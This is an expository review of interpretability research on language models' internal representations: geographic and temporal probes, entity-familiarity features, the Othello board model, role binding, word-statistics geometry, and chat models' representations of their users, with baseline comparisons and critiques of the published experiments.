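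Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name through Meta's 2023 family of Llama-2 models and recorded the vector at the name's last token in every layer. They then fitted linear probes to predict coordinates or dates from these vectors, and tested them on names left out of the fit. In the largest model, with 70 billion weights, the probe reached an R² of 0.91 for places in the world and 0.86 for US places, but only 0.36 for New York City. Probes with a hidden layer of 256 units did hardly any better, so a linear probe could recover nearly all the information they found.

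Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Adding a question about the place's location to the prompt made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores. The model therefore seems to make the location available whenever it processes the name, even without a question about it. This is useful for predicting text because almost any statement about the place could come next.

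A probe could produce a good map even if the network stored no geography beyond a separate direction for each country. The probe could learn from the labels to assign each direction the latitude and longitude of that country's centre. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one whole country at a time when fitting the probe. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places that the probe put closer to its true location than it put the place itself, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 0.

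For the largest model, the probe's error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the data used to fit it left out the place's country. For New York City, leaving out a borough raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433, not far from the error expected from guessing. Leaving out a century hardly changed the error for historical figures (0.115 and 0.119). The probe usually placed a missing country in the right direction from the others but not at the right spot. This is only weak evidence against the network having a separate direction for each country, as Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge, because the network could also have directions for larger regions that contain several countries.

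### What the spelling gives away

Garg measured how much of the published probes' scores the spelling of the names could explain. He counted the two- to four-character fragments in each name and trained ordinary predictors on the counts, using the same training and test names as the probes. He used these predictors' scores as the floor and set the ceiling to 1.

| Names | Probe, R² (70B model) | Spelling floor, R² | Share of the range above the floor (7B / 70B model) |
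|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| US places | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.36 | 0.33 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.46 / 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.75 / 0.86 |
| Headlines | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.21 / 0.54 |

Spelling alone accounts for half to two thirds of the raw scores for world and US places. The probes still recover 63% to 77% of the range above this spelling-only floor, so Llama-2 must supply a good deal of information that cannot be learned from the spelling of the training names. For New York City, the larger model's score is within the floor's confidence interval (0.29 to 0.37) and the smaller model's is below it. Gurnee and Tegmark took the larger model's better result as a sign that language models might eventually form detailed maps of single cities, but it could equally mean that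 the larger model makes better use of borough names and numbers in the strings.

The percentages are approximate, since a better predictor trained on spelling would raise the floor. The spelling floor also doesn't account for simple word associations, such as how often "Lyon" and "France" occur near each other, and a network could exceed it by a wide margin using only those.

### Whether the model uses the coordinates

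To find out whether Llama-2 uses this information, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single units whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe's. One unit in the smallest model had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They tested this unit on one song, one film and one book, using prompts that named the work and its creator and ended in "was written in 19". When they fixed the unit at different values, the most likely decade changed.

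They also switched off four such units, one at a time, and listed the ten passages in which this most worsened the model's prediction of the next token. For one of the space units, the next token was "Europe" in five of the ten. For the date unit from the first experiment, the next token was a digit of a year in only two passages, while in seven it continued the title of a song, album or cartoon. The unit can shift a date, but it may ordinarily have more to do with popular culture than with dates.

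Gurnee and Tegmark call the existence of these units very strong evidence that the model uses spatial and temporal features. That claim seems too strong for results from a handful of units and prompts. A more direct test would be to move a city's vector along the probe's latitude direction and check whether the model then gives a different country, climate or neighbouring city.

### Features that mark familiar names

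A name can also be one about which the model has little to recall. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found directions that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones in Google's Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network trained to rewrite a vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b,

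where nearly all the numbers a are zero for any one input. Each direction d is a candidate feature, and its number a shows how active it is.

The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. For each of the four types, they scored each feature by how often it was active on known names minus how often it was active on unknown ones. A feature active on 90% of the known players and 10% of the unknown ones, for example, would score 0.80 for players. They kept the features whose lowest score across the four types was highest, so a feature that worked only for basketball players would rank low.

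In the smallest Gemma model, the best "known" feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", while the best "unknown" feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". These general features were most common in the middle layers. As expected, the unknown features were active more often and the known features less often on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

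Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, which Google had trained only to continue text, and then changed them in the chat version. They asked 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the feature for unknown names made the small model refuse to answer nearly every time. Adding the feature for known names reduced refusals slightly and could make the model invent an answer about a player who doesn't exist. For comparison, they also added randomly chosen features at the same strength. The added vectors were about twice as long as the vector they changed, so they may have pushed the model well outside its normal range.

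To avoid this problem, the researchers also altered the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown direction. Refusals then fell sharply, which suggests that the model normally relies on this direction. Part of the mechanism involves attention heads, which copy information between positions in the text. Some of these heads normally fetch facts from the last token of a name, but adding the unknown feature made them attend less to the name, even when the model had facts about the named entity. Effects in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 were similar but weaker.

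The features may represent familiarity rather than knowledge. A model answers more questions correctly about names that occur often in its training text, so a feature that tracked only how common a name is would separate known from unknown names almost as well. It would also respond correctly to misspellings and new song titles. A useful control would match known and unknown names for frequency. Ferrando and colleagues warn that the ability to tell known from unknown names may be specific to recalling facts and may not extend to other kinds of self-knowledge.

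### A network that tracks an Othello board

Unlike the location of Paris, which is the same in every text, the state of a game changes with every move. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, four of which are filled at the start. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who owns each square.

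Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square that a player can fill, and it received no rules and no picture of the board. After training, its most likely next move was illegal in 0.01% of positions, compared with 93.29% before training. When the researchers removed all games with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate on normal games was still 0.02%, so memorisation can't explain the model's legal moves in games it never saw.

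They then trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probe got 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. The best probe with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong, while the error on the untrained network stayed above 25%. They concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

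Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the problem lay in the labels. They labelled discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of as black or white. Linear probes on the same network then classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly.

The two sets of labels contain the same information once we know whose turn it is, but a linear probe can't convert one into the other. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc belongs to the player to move if

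m = c × t

is +1. Since t × t = 1, it follows that c = m × t. A weighted sum of m and t can't compute this product. If the network encodes only m and t, the average vector for a black disc is the same as for a white one when each player owns such discs equally often. Using "mine" and "yours" suits the training task, because the rules for a legal move are the same for both colours. As with the sex of the first person in Hinton's family trees, the network had no need for the property that seemed natural to the experimenters.

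### How much of the board follows from the moves

A probe can guess many squares correctly without tracking colour changes, since unplayed squares are empty and some discs keep their original colour. The random-weight baseline that Nanda and colleagues report doesn't measure how many squares can be guessed this way. It reached at most 37%, although always answering "empty" would be right for about 46% of squares in the games that Garg tested. Garg's floor comes from a predictor that is given the square's position, whether anyone has played there, who did, and how long ago, which amounts to the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. The ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves fully determine the board.

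| Labels | Floor | Linear probe | Share recovered | Nonlinear probe | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Mine, theirs, empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

The linear black/white probe did worse than a predictor that ignores all colour changes. Adding the network's activations to that predictor changed linear accuracy by only −0.001. When the labels were "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white, adding the activations raised accuracy by 0.18. The network therefore encodes the result of the colour changes relative to the player to move.

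The network probably holds more information than the nonlinear black/white result shows, because Garg fitted his probes on far fewer positions than the original researchers, whose best nonlinear probe was right for 98.3% of squares. Measured from the same 80% floor, that would be about (0.983 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.92 of the way to perfect accuracy, the same as for the linear probe with the better labels. The comparison is rough because the test games differ.

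### Changing one disc

The Othello network also allows an unusually precise intervention, because the game's rules determine how the output should change. Li, Hopkins and colleagues chose a disc in a given position, such as a white disc on E6, and adjusted the network's activations until their nonlinear probe classified the disc as black. They repeated this in every later layer, because those layers could otherwise restore the original colour from information the change had missed. If the network uses the represented board, it should then predict the moves that are legal on the altered board.

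Nanda and colleagues replaced this procedure with a single vector addition in each layer. To turn an opponent's disc into the current player's, they added the "mine" direction for that square. They tested this on 1,000 cases. In each case, they took as many of the network's most likely moves as there were legal moves on the altered board, then counted the legal moves that were missing and the illegal moves that were included.

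| Change | No intervention | Adjustment with the nonlinear probe | Adding the linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a disc's colour | 2.72 errors | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Removing a disc | 2.73 errors | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The average of 0.10 means about one error per ten positions. The method worked even when no legal game could have led to the altered board. In such cases the network had no similar positions from its training games to look up, so its later layers must compute legal moves from the represented discs.

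The network seems to use both its representation of the board and some shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the complete board becomes readable, and this becomes more common towards the end. Most empty squares are legal moves by then, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet changing the board representation in late positions still changed the predicted moves correctly, with 0.112 errors on average.

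Other experiments support the basic finding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly identical accuracies for the "mine" and "yours" labels, and finds that linear probes succeed even on a one-layer network. This makes it less likely that the network replays the game move by move, since one layer could hardly do that. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs, including versions of Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello. They report up to 99% accuracy on a test they call unsupervised grounding, and closely similar board features across the models.

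Of the cases so far, the Othello board comes closest to meeting the conditions for a world model set by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. A linear probe on the activations recovers the board much better than a linear function of the moves does, the list of legal moves doesn't determine the colour of every disc, and changing the represented board changes the output as the rules require. But every training game used the same small board and fixed rules. Predicting legal moves is almost the same task as tracking that board, whereas a network trained on ordinary text can reduce its error in many other ways.

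### Who did what in a sentence

The people and objects in a text don't have fixed positions like the squares on a board, so a language model has to attach each property or action to the right one. This is the same binding problem that CLIP has with coloured shapes. According to Gurnee and Tegmark, earlier experiments showed that linear probes can read an entity's changing properties from a language model's activations at different points in a text. Those experiments leave open how the activations distinguish one entity from another.

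Take the sentence "the actor will see the chef". As with the coloured shapes, a plain sum of its word vectors would be the same for "the chef will see the actor". Garg's letter fragments and other bags of features have the same weakness. Zhang and McCoy propose that networks instead store each word, the filler, multiplied by a vector for its role:

h = actor ⊗ subject + see ⊗ verb + chef ⊗ object.

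The symbol ⊗ stands for the *outer product*, a table that contains every number of one vector multiplied by every number of the other.

This example leaves out the verb. Suppose the vector for "actor" is (2, 1), the vector for "chef" is (1, 3), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). The first column of the table then holds the subject's vector, and the second holds the object's.

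| Sentence | First column | Second column | Plain sum of the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actor will see the chef | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | (3, 4) |
| The chef will see the actor | (1, 3) | (2, 1) | (3, 4) |

The tables differ even though the plain sums are equal. Multiplying the table by (1, 0) picks out the first column, which identifies who sees. In a real network, the columns would not be this tidy because a further linear map mixes the table's entries. A linear probe can still recover the subject as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others and the mixing loses no information.

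Zhang and McCoy tested the idea on sentences of this form, using 77 occupations and five verbs, and fitted the formula to the vectors that several models produced. For three language models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, the formula accounted for more than 60% of the variance in the vector at the full stop. For models designed to turn whole sentences into vectors, it accounted for more than 90% of the variance. In their small networks that copy or reverse sequences, they also replaced the network's own vector with one built from the formula, and the output was still correct 99.97% of the time. This showed that the later computation could work with the constructed vector, which a good fit alone could not establish.

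The sentences all have the same word order, so the "subject" is always the second word and the "object" the last. The role vectors could therefore represent positions rather than who sees whom. A passive sentence such as "the chef will be seen by the actor" would distinguish these possibilities. The test also uses roles that are fixed in advance by grammar. In "the actor is tall and the chef is short", the network would have to attach each height to a person mentioned in that text. The same formula could describe this as tall ⊗ actor + short ⊗ chef, but the word "actor" would not be enough to distinguish two actors in the same text. Success with subjects and objects does not show that language models solve this harder problem in the same way.

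### How word counts can produce a circle or a map

Probes for places and dates may succeed because of a regularity in how often words occur near each other in ordinary text. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show that these counts are enough to produce circles of months, curved lines of years and rough maps. Their theory concerns word vectors that depend only on such counts.

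Let Pᵢ be the probability of word i, and let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur in the same short stretch of text. Their association is

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

The association between two words is zero if they occur together as often as they would by chance, and positive if they occur together more often. Training gives each word a vector so that the dot product of two words' vectors is as close as possible to their association. The best way to do this with few dimensions is to use the leading eigenvectors of the table M, the patterns that account for most of it.

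Karkada and colleagues assume that the association between two months depends only on the time between them. March and April would then be as closely associated as August and September. For a smaller example, suppose that each of the four seasons has an association of 1 with itself, 0.5 with each neighbouring season and 0.1 with the opposite season.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
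| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Summer | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Multiplying this table by the pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) or (0, 1, 0, −1) returns the same pattern times 0.9. Scaling both patterns to length 1 and multiplying them by √0.9 gives each season two coordinates: winter (0.67, 0), spring (0, 0.67), summer (−0.67, 0) and autumn (0, −0.67). The seasons lie on a circle in the right order, although the table contains only the strength of association between pairs of words. The vectors have two more dimensions. One is the same for all four seasons, and the other, which is much smaller, separates winter and summer from spring and autumn.

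The same argument works for twelve months. Let C(k) be the association between months k apart. The waves cos(2πni/12) and sin(2πni/12), where i is the number of the month and n is the number of cycles in a year, are both eigenvectors of the table, with the eigenvalue

λₙ = Σ C(k) cos(2πnk/12),

where the sum runs over the twelve possible intervals k. This holds because C is the same forwards and backwards, so the sine terms cancel. If the association falls smoothly with time, the slowest wave has the largest eigenvalue. A picture of the two strongest dimensions therefore shows a circle, and the faster waves add smaller ripples in the others.

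Years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. The strongest dimension rises steadily from the earliest year to the latest, so a linear probe can read dates from it. Adding dimensions that vary in faster waves reduces the remaining error. Karkada and colleagues prove that with r dimensions, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/r for a quantity such as time and 1/√r for a map. Halving the bound on the error for a map therefore takes about four times as many dimensions.

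They compared these predictions with word vectors trained on Wikipedia and with language model activations, and found close agreement for months and years. For the 48 contiguous US states, they calculated the vectors that would result if association depended only on the distance between the states' centres. The leading dimensions of the real vectors varied across the country in much the same way, but the match was less exact than for months.

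### Why the circle survives without its own counts

If the circle depended on how often the months occur together, removing those counts should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues deleted all the associations between months from a table for 25,000 words and computed vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the correct order. (They left May out of the picture, presumably because "may" is usually a verb.)

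The information survived in other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" the other way round. To see why this is enough, suppose that each word i is most common at a time of year tᵢ, and that its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is positive near the word's own season and negative far from it. If two words depend on each other only through the time of year, then averaging over the year gives an association that depends only on tᵢ − tⱼ. All seasonal words therefore share one circular pattern. The associations between months make up only 144 of the table's 625 million entries, so deleting them hardly changes it.

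A few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but number words such as "one" to "seventeen" were not. In this explanation, the real seasons are essential because they affect what people write about. This makes the word counts regular, and training turns that regularity into a circle.

### Whether word counts compete with a map

Contrary to a common inference, a network with a circle of months or a map of states need not have learned more than which words go together. The word vectors in these experiments were trained only on co-occurrence, and they have the same shapes. The co-occurrence account is still compatible with the claim that the network has a map. If the distances between the vectors for states follow the distances between the states, the vectors form a map, and Karkada and colleagues explain how a network could have learned it from text.

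It is still uncertain how much of Llama-2's map the word counts explain. Gurnee and Tegmark note that earlier attempts to recover coordinates from word vectors and similar statistics covered only a few hundred well-known cities and gave fairly weak correlations. Their own probes covered nearly 40,000 places, many of which might appear in text too rarely for a simple method to place. The best test would train word vectors on the same text as Llama-2, probe them on the same place names, and use their score as the baseline instead of spelling. If Llama-2 scored no better, its map would add nothing to the counts, while a higher score would show that it had combined facts in ways that pairs of words can't capture.

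The Othello and actor-and-chef examples are different because the answer depends on the current input. A fixed word vector for the move "F4" is the same in every game, so it can't show who owns F4 now. Fixed vectors for "actor" and "chef" can't show who sees whom either. Word counts may shape a network's initial vectors, but its layers have to compute the rest from the input. Karkada and colleagues give a small example in language models. When the context makes clear that "May" is a month, the representations of the months form a progressively better circle through the layers, an effect that their theory of word counts does not yet explain.

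## What chat models encode about their user

Users often give a chat model clues about themselves. Mentioning a husband, a pension or a school test hints at the user's gender or age, and a good answer about clothes or exercise may depend on these attributes. A *user model* is an internal representation of such attributes that the chat model uses to compute its answers. User models are hard to test for mainly because a probe may detect only the words that serve as clues, even if the network has not combined them into anything like a description of a person.

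### Role-played users and two kinds of probe

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a model of the user inside Llama-2-Chat-13B, a chat model with 13 billion weights. They studied four attributes: age (child, adolescent, adult or older adult), gender (male or female), education (some schooling, high school, or college and beyond) and socioeconomic status (lower, middle or upper).

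The researchers could not find a collection of real conversations labeled with the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 conversations between an assistant and an imaginary user. The instruction for a male user, for example, gave the gender and added "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender." GPT-4 then guessed the attributes from the finished conversations. It agreed with the assigned label in 88% of cases for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status, but it often couldn't determine education unless the user stated it. The researchers also generated conversations with non-binary users but dropped them, partly because the resulting probes did not distinguish gender identity from sexual orientation.

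They trained two kinds of linear probe on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the rest. For the *reading probe*, they added the beginning of a reply after the user's last message, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and took the network's vector at the last token. For the *control probe*, they took the vector at the end of the user's last message, just before the model answers. In the best layers, the reading probes were right for 94% to 98% of conversations and the control probes for 91% to 96%.

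The phrase added for the reading probe makes the user's gender the natural next word. The probe's score therefore shows that Llama-2-Chat can infer gender when prompted, much as a person could after reading the conversation. The control probe better tests whether the model keeps track of the user, because it is applied where the text doesn't prompt for information about them.

Accuracy generally rose with depth, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text. But each probe reads the vector at only one position, and attention copies information from earlier words to that position gradually, over many layers. Accuracy would therefore rise even if the layers only collected telltale words there.

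### How much the wording gives away

In an October 2026 preprint, Garg tested how well the attributes can be predicted from text alone. He trained a simple classifier on counts of words, word pairs and short character fragments in the same conversations. The table compares its accuracy with that of the published probes. The last column shows its accuracy when trained only on conversations generated by GPT-3.5 and tested on conversations generated by Llama-2-Chat.

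| Attribute | Reading probe | Control probe | Word counts (95% interval) | Word counts, new writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | no data |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.90 |

Every reading probe scores within the word classifier's interval, and every control probe scores below the classifier. With the classifier's accuracy as the floor and a ceiling of 1, the reading probe for gender recovers

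U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25

of the range above the floor. Garg reports 0.27, and the small difference comes from rounding. A floor of 0.918, for instance, rounds to 0.92 and gives 0.27. Either figure is very uncertain. At the lower end of the floor's interval, U would be 0.45, and at the upper end it would be 0. The test set for gender had 480 conversations, so the two-point advantage amounts to about ten of them.

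The classifier did about as well when it saw only the imaginary user's messages (0.91 to 0.98), so those messages contain the clues. Garg attributes the lower scores in the last column partly to the writing style of the model that produced the conversations. This explanation fits age and socioeconomic status, where classifiers trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations scored 0.93 and 0.97. It explains little for gender, where such a classifier scored 0.77, compared with 0.76 for one trained on GPT-3.5's conversations. Llama-2-Chat's conversations probably contain fewer signs of gender.

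These results mean that the probe scores can't be used as evidence for a user model, but the results aren't evidence against one either. The writers of the conversations were told to reveal the attribute, so a simple baseline that uses only the text already scores close to the maximum, and a probe can hardly do better. Even a network with an excellent user model would get the same score, because it would have to build that model from the same words. Under the conditions that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg set for a world model, the attributes in these conversations don't count as learned, because a function of the input about as simple as the probe can already extract them.

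A better test would use messages in which the obvious words suggest something false about the user. Suppose a user writes, "My grandmother has just retired, and I want to find her a hobby." A word classifier might guess that the user is old because "retired" and "hobby" are common in conversations with older users. A network that represents the user separately from the people they mention should not make that mistake.

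### Real writers

Chen and colleagues also tested their gender probes, without refitting them, on comments by 3,044 Reddit users whose accounts were labeled with their gender. They gave the model five comments per person. The reading probe scored 0.85 and the control probe 0.70, where guessing scores 0.50. This is more convincing than the result for role-played users, because Reddit comments differ from the role-played conversations in topic and style, and a probe that had only learned patterns in GPT-3.5's writing would do badly on them.

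Garg did not test a word classifier on the Reddit comments, so the comparison still lacks a baseline. He shows how informative such a test can be with an example about a different claim. Marks and Tegmark had trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, using statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller, and then tested them on statements about Spanish translations. The probes scored 0.97 on the translations, while a word classifier trained in the same way scored 0.49, no better than guessing. If a word classifier trained on the role-played conversations did as badly on Reddit, the gender probe's 0.85 would be good evidence that Llama-2-Chat supplies something beyond the words. If the classifier scored 0.80, the words alone could account for most of the probe's score.

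On Reddit messages, the control probe, which reads the model's state when no one has asked about gender, lost much more accuracy than the reading probe. Chen and colleagues suggest that it transferred badly because their training conversations didn't include responding to this kind of message. Alternatively, the model may infer gender mainly when prompted to. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

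The researchers then built a dashboard that showed the probes' readings next to the chat, and 19 people used it while asking for advice about an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. But all 19 participants had college degrees and at least 17 were between 18 and 34. A dashboard that always displayed "adult, college, female" would have been right at least 82% of the time for this group.

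The dashboard classified one male participant as female, although he had said nothing explicit about his gender, and the chatbot was suggesting dresses to him. Chen and colleagues observed several cases in which the reading was wrong about the person but matched how the model was treating them. We would expect this from a user model, since it can affect an answer even when it is wrong. But the participant's wording could have produced both the reading and the dress suggestions, so only changing the internal vector can show whether it affects the suggestions.

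### Changing the representation of the user

To test for such an effect, Chen and colleagues wrote, for each attribute, 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as "How should I style my hair for a formal event?" They generated two answers to each question, pushing the network's vectors towards female for one, for example, and towards male for the other. They pushed the vectors by adding the probe's direction, multiplied by 8, in each of ten middle layers (20 to 29) throughout the answer. GPT-4 then had to match each answer to the group it was pushed towards.

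| Attribute | Contrast | Success with control probes | Success with reading probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Older adult and adolescent | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Gender | Female and male | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Education | College and some schooling | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Socioeconomic status | High and low | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The lowest result in the table was 24 of 30 questions. Guessing would succeed at most half the time, so the chance of doing at least that well by guessing is below one in a thousand. The control probes worked better for all four attributes, although they were slightly less accurate at reading them. As with the five invented faces, the best direction for reading an attribute is not necessarily the best one for changing it.

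In one example, a user in Los Angeles asked for the best way to get to Hawaii. The model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers shifted its representation of the user towards low socioeconomic status, it claimed that there were no direct flights. Similarly, a participant in the dashboard study asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, and the chatbot planned eight days when he set his status to low.

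Garg's re-analysis doesn't affect this evidence, because the success rates depend on the model's answers rather than on how well the probes classify conversations. Even if word counts predicted gender perfectly, they couldn't explain why adding a vector changes the recommended hairstyle from a fade to a French twist. The interventions show that the later layers respond to these directions and that the answers change in line with common stereotypes about the group.

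It is less clear that the directions represent the user. The control probes learned to separate the model's states after messages by role-played women and men, and those messages differed in topic and tone. Adding the direction may therefore reproduce the model's state after a message with a certain tone, whoever wrote it. The education examples fit this reading. When the researchers added the "some schooling" direction and asked about molecular biology, the answer compared DNA to a "special book", described RNA as a delivery boy and included emojis. One might talk to a young child that way, and "some schooling" in this dataset means elementary or middle school. The direction could represent low education, youth or children's language. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the attributes were independent.

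The flight example is harder to explain by tone, because the claim about direct flights is false at any level of formality. It suggests that the direction encodes something about money or price. The direction could represent an attribute of the user or a general preference for cheap options, which would produce similar answers to this question.

The main results also don't include a comparison with random directions of the same length. Like others that add a strong vector, these interventions don't show how much the model depends on its information about the user during ordinary conversations.

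### Writing style and sign-off names

If wording alone can change a model's answers, a direction that seems to represent gender may partly represent style. Van Koevering and Field (2026) studied the effect of wording in *It's How You Ask*, using 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each request twice, once with more and once with fewer of the features that linguists have found to be more common in women's English, such as hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), expressive adjectives ("lovely") and "we" instead of "I". Human raters judged that 57 of 60 sampled rewrites still asked for the same task.

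The prompt version with more of these features tended to produce plainer and less formal responses, most clearly in emails and job applications. Imitation of the prompt explained only part of this, since the prompt's score on each measure of complexity accounted for at most 34% of the variation in the response, and usually much less. Politeness didn't differ reliably between the responses, although it differed greatly between the two sets of prompts.

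The researchers also added an instruction to sign off with a common male or female name. The name's gender had no significant effect on the complexity of the text, while the effect of style remained. They then probed Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, using its average vector over the prompt. A linear probe classified the two styles with an accuracy of 0.988 and the name's gender with an accuracy of 0.717.

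Van Koevering and Field conclude that the network encodes the name's gender more weakly than style and doesn't use it when it writes. The probe scores are poor evidence for this. The prompts used only ten names per gender, so a lookup table of 20 names would classify every prompt correctly, and 0.717 is very low by comparison. Averaging probably explains the low score, because the name is only one or two tokens in a whole prompt and hardly changes the average vector, whereas hedges, pronouns and adjectives occur throughout the text. A probe at the name itself could give a quite different result.

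The style score also has a high baseline, because the rewriting added and removed particular words that a simple search can find. Probes on the averaged token embeddings, before the first layer, did no better than guessing, which is strange because an average of word vectors should still show whether a text contains words like "maybe" and "lovely". The embeddings may vary too little for a probe with a fixed weight penalty, a problem that also lowered the scores of the untrained DINOv3. If so, the jump from 0.50 to 0.96 after one layer is due more to the probe's limitations than to what the network computes.

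The outputs are more informative than the probes, but have limitations. According to a footnote, the paper's results come from GPT-4 unless otherwise stated, so the finding that names have no effect seems to apply to GPT-4 and not to the Llama model whose activations the researchers probed. The researchers also measured outcomes like word length and reading ease, which a sign-off name is unlikely to affect. A question about formal wear would be a fairer test of whether a model uses the gender of a name.

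To see where style affects the output, Van Koevering and Field replaced all of a layer's activations for one version of a prompt with those for the other. The output changed most when they did this in the first eight layers. But replacing an entire early layer is close to replacing the prompt, so the result isn't specific to style. They also added the style probe's direction while the model was writing, which made the text more hesitant, though it became incoherent outside a narrow range of strengths. This direction seems to control how the model writes, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it represents who the user is.

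The study shows that the style of a request can change the answer even when the user doesn't mention gender. Three participants in the dashboard study reported getting more detailed answers after they set their gender to male. This could reflect a stereotype about men, or the gender direction could partly encode the difference between hesitant and direct requests. Testing Chen and colleagues' probes on these paired rewrites would help distinguish the two explanations, since the same person could have written both versions.

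### A map of groups that the answers barely follow

Researchers can also compare a model's representation of a group with facts about real people. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026), another single-author preprint, does this for people described in the prompt. Researchers sometimes use language models to imitate survey respondents, for instance by telling the model that a person is a Democrat aged 18 to 29 and asking how that person would answer. The described person is not the user, but here too one can test whether the network distinguishes groups correctly and whether its answers depend on the distinction.

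Robbani took 169 groups, each defined by a pair of attributes, from 15 rounds of surveys by the Pew Research Center. For every two groups with the same pair of attributes, he measured how far apart their answers were. On a question with two options, this distance is the difference in percentages, so if 60% of one group and 40% of another agree with a statement, the distance is 0.20. He averaged the distances over up to 300 questions. He then gave Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, a description of each group and measured the distances between the model's internal vectors. Finally, he correlated the two sets of distances, which is a form of representational similarity analysis.

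He did this for the full vector after each layer and for the output of each of the network's 1,024 attention heads. With so many candidates, the best head will show some correlation by chance. When he shuffled the groups, the best head still reached correlations of about 0.34 to 0.46 in the highest 5% of cases. He therefore chose the best head on one part of the data, such as three of his four prompt wordings, and scored it on the rest.

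| Attributes that define the groups | Correlation with survey distances (best head, held-out) | Effect of swapping layer 11 on answers (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.59–0.63 | 0.022 |
| Education and income | 0.58–0.63 | 0.23 |
| Religion and party | 0.50–0.52 | 0.15 |
| Race and party | 0.41–0.52 | 0.11 |
| Race and political ideology | 0.30–0.41 | 0.0020 |
| Race and religion | 0.21–0.32 | 0.27 |

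Some of this agreement comes from the wording of the descriptions. "Ages 18–29" is closer in wording to "ages 30–49" than to "ages 65 and over", and neighbouring age groups also tend to have similar opinions. As a baseline, Robbani used the distances between the descriptions in a small text encoder, which alone correlated with the survey at 0.21 to 0.64. He then controlled for these distances in one layer 11 head that did well for all six kinds of group. Its correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.59 for five of them, though it fell from 0.67 to 0.35 for education and income. For the sixth, race and religion, the remaining 0.23 could be chance. The network therefore seems to arrange most of these groups partly by their opinions, and not only by how similar their descriptions are. The same pattern appeared in Qwen3-8B, a model from another family.

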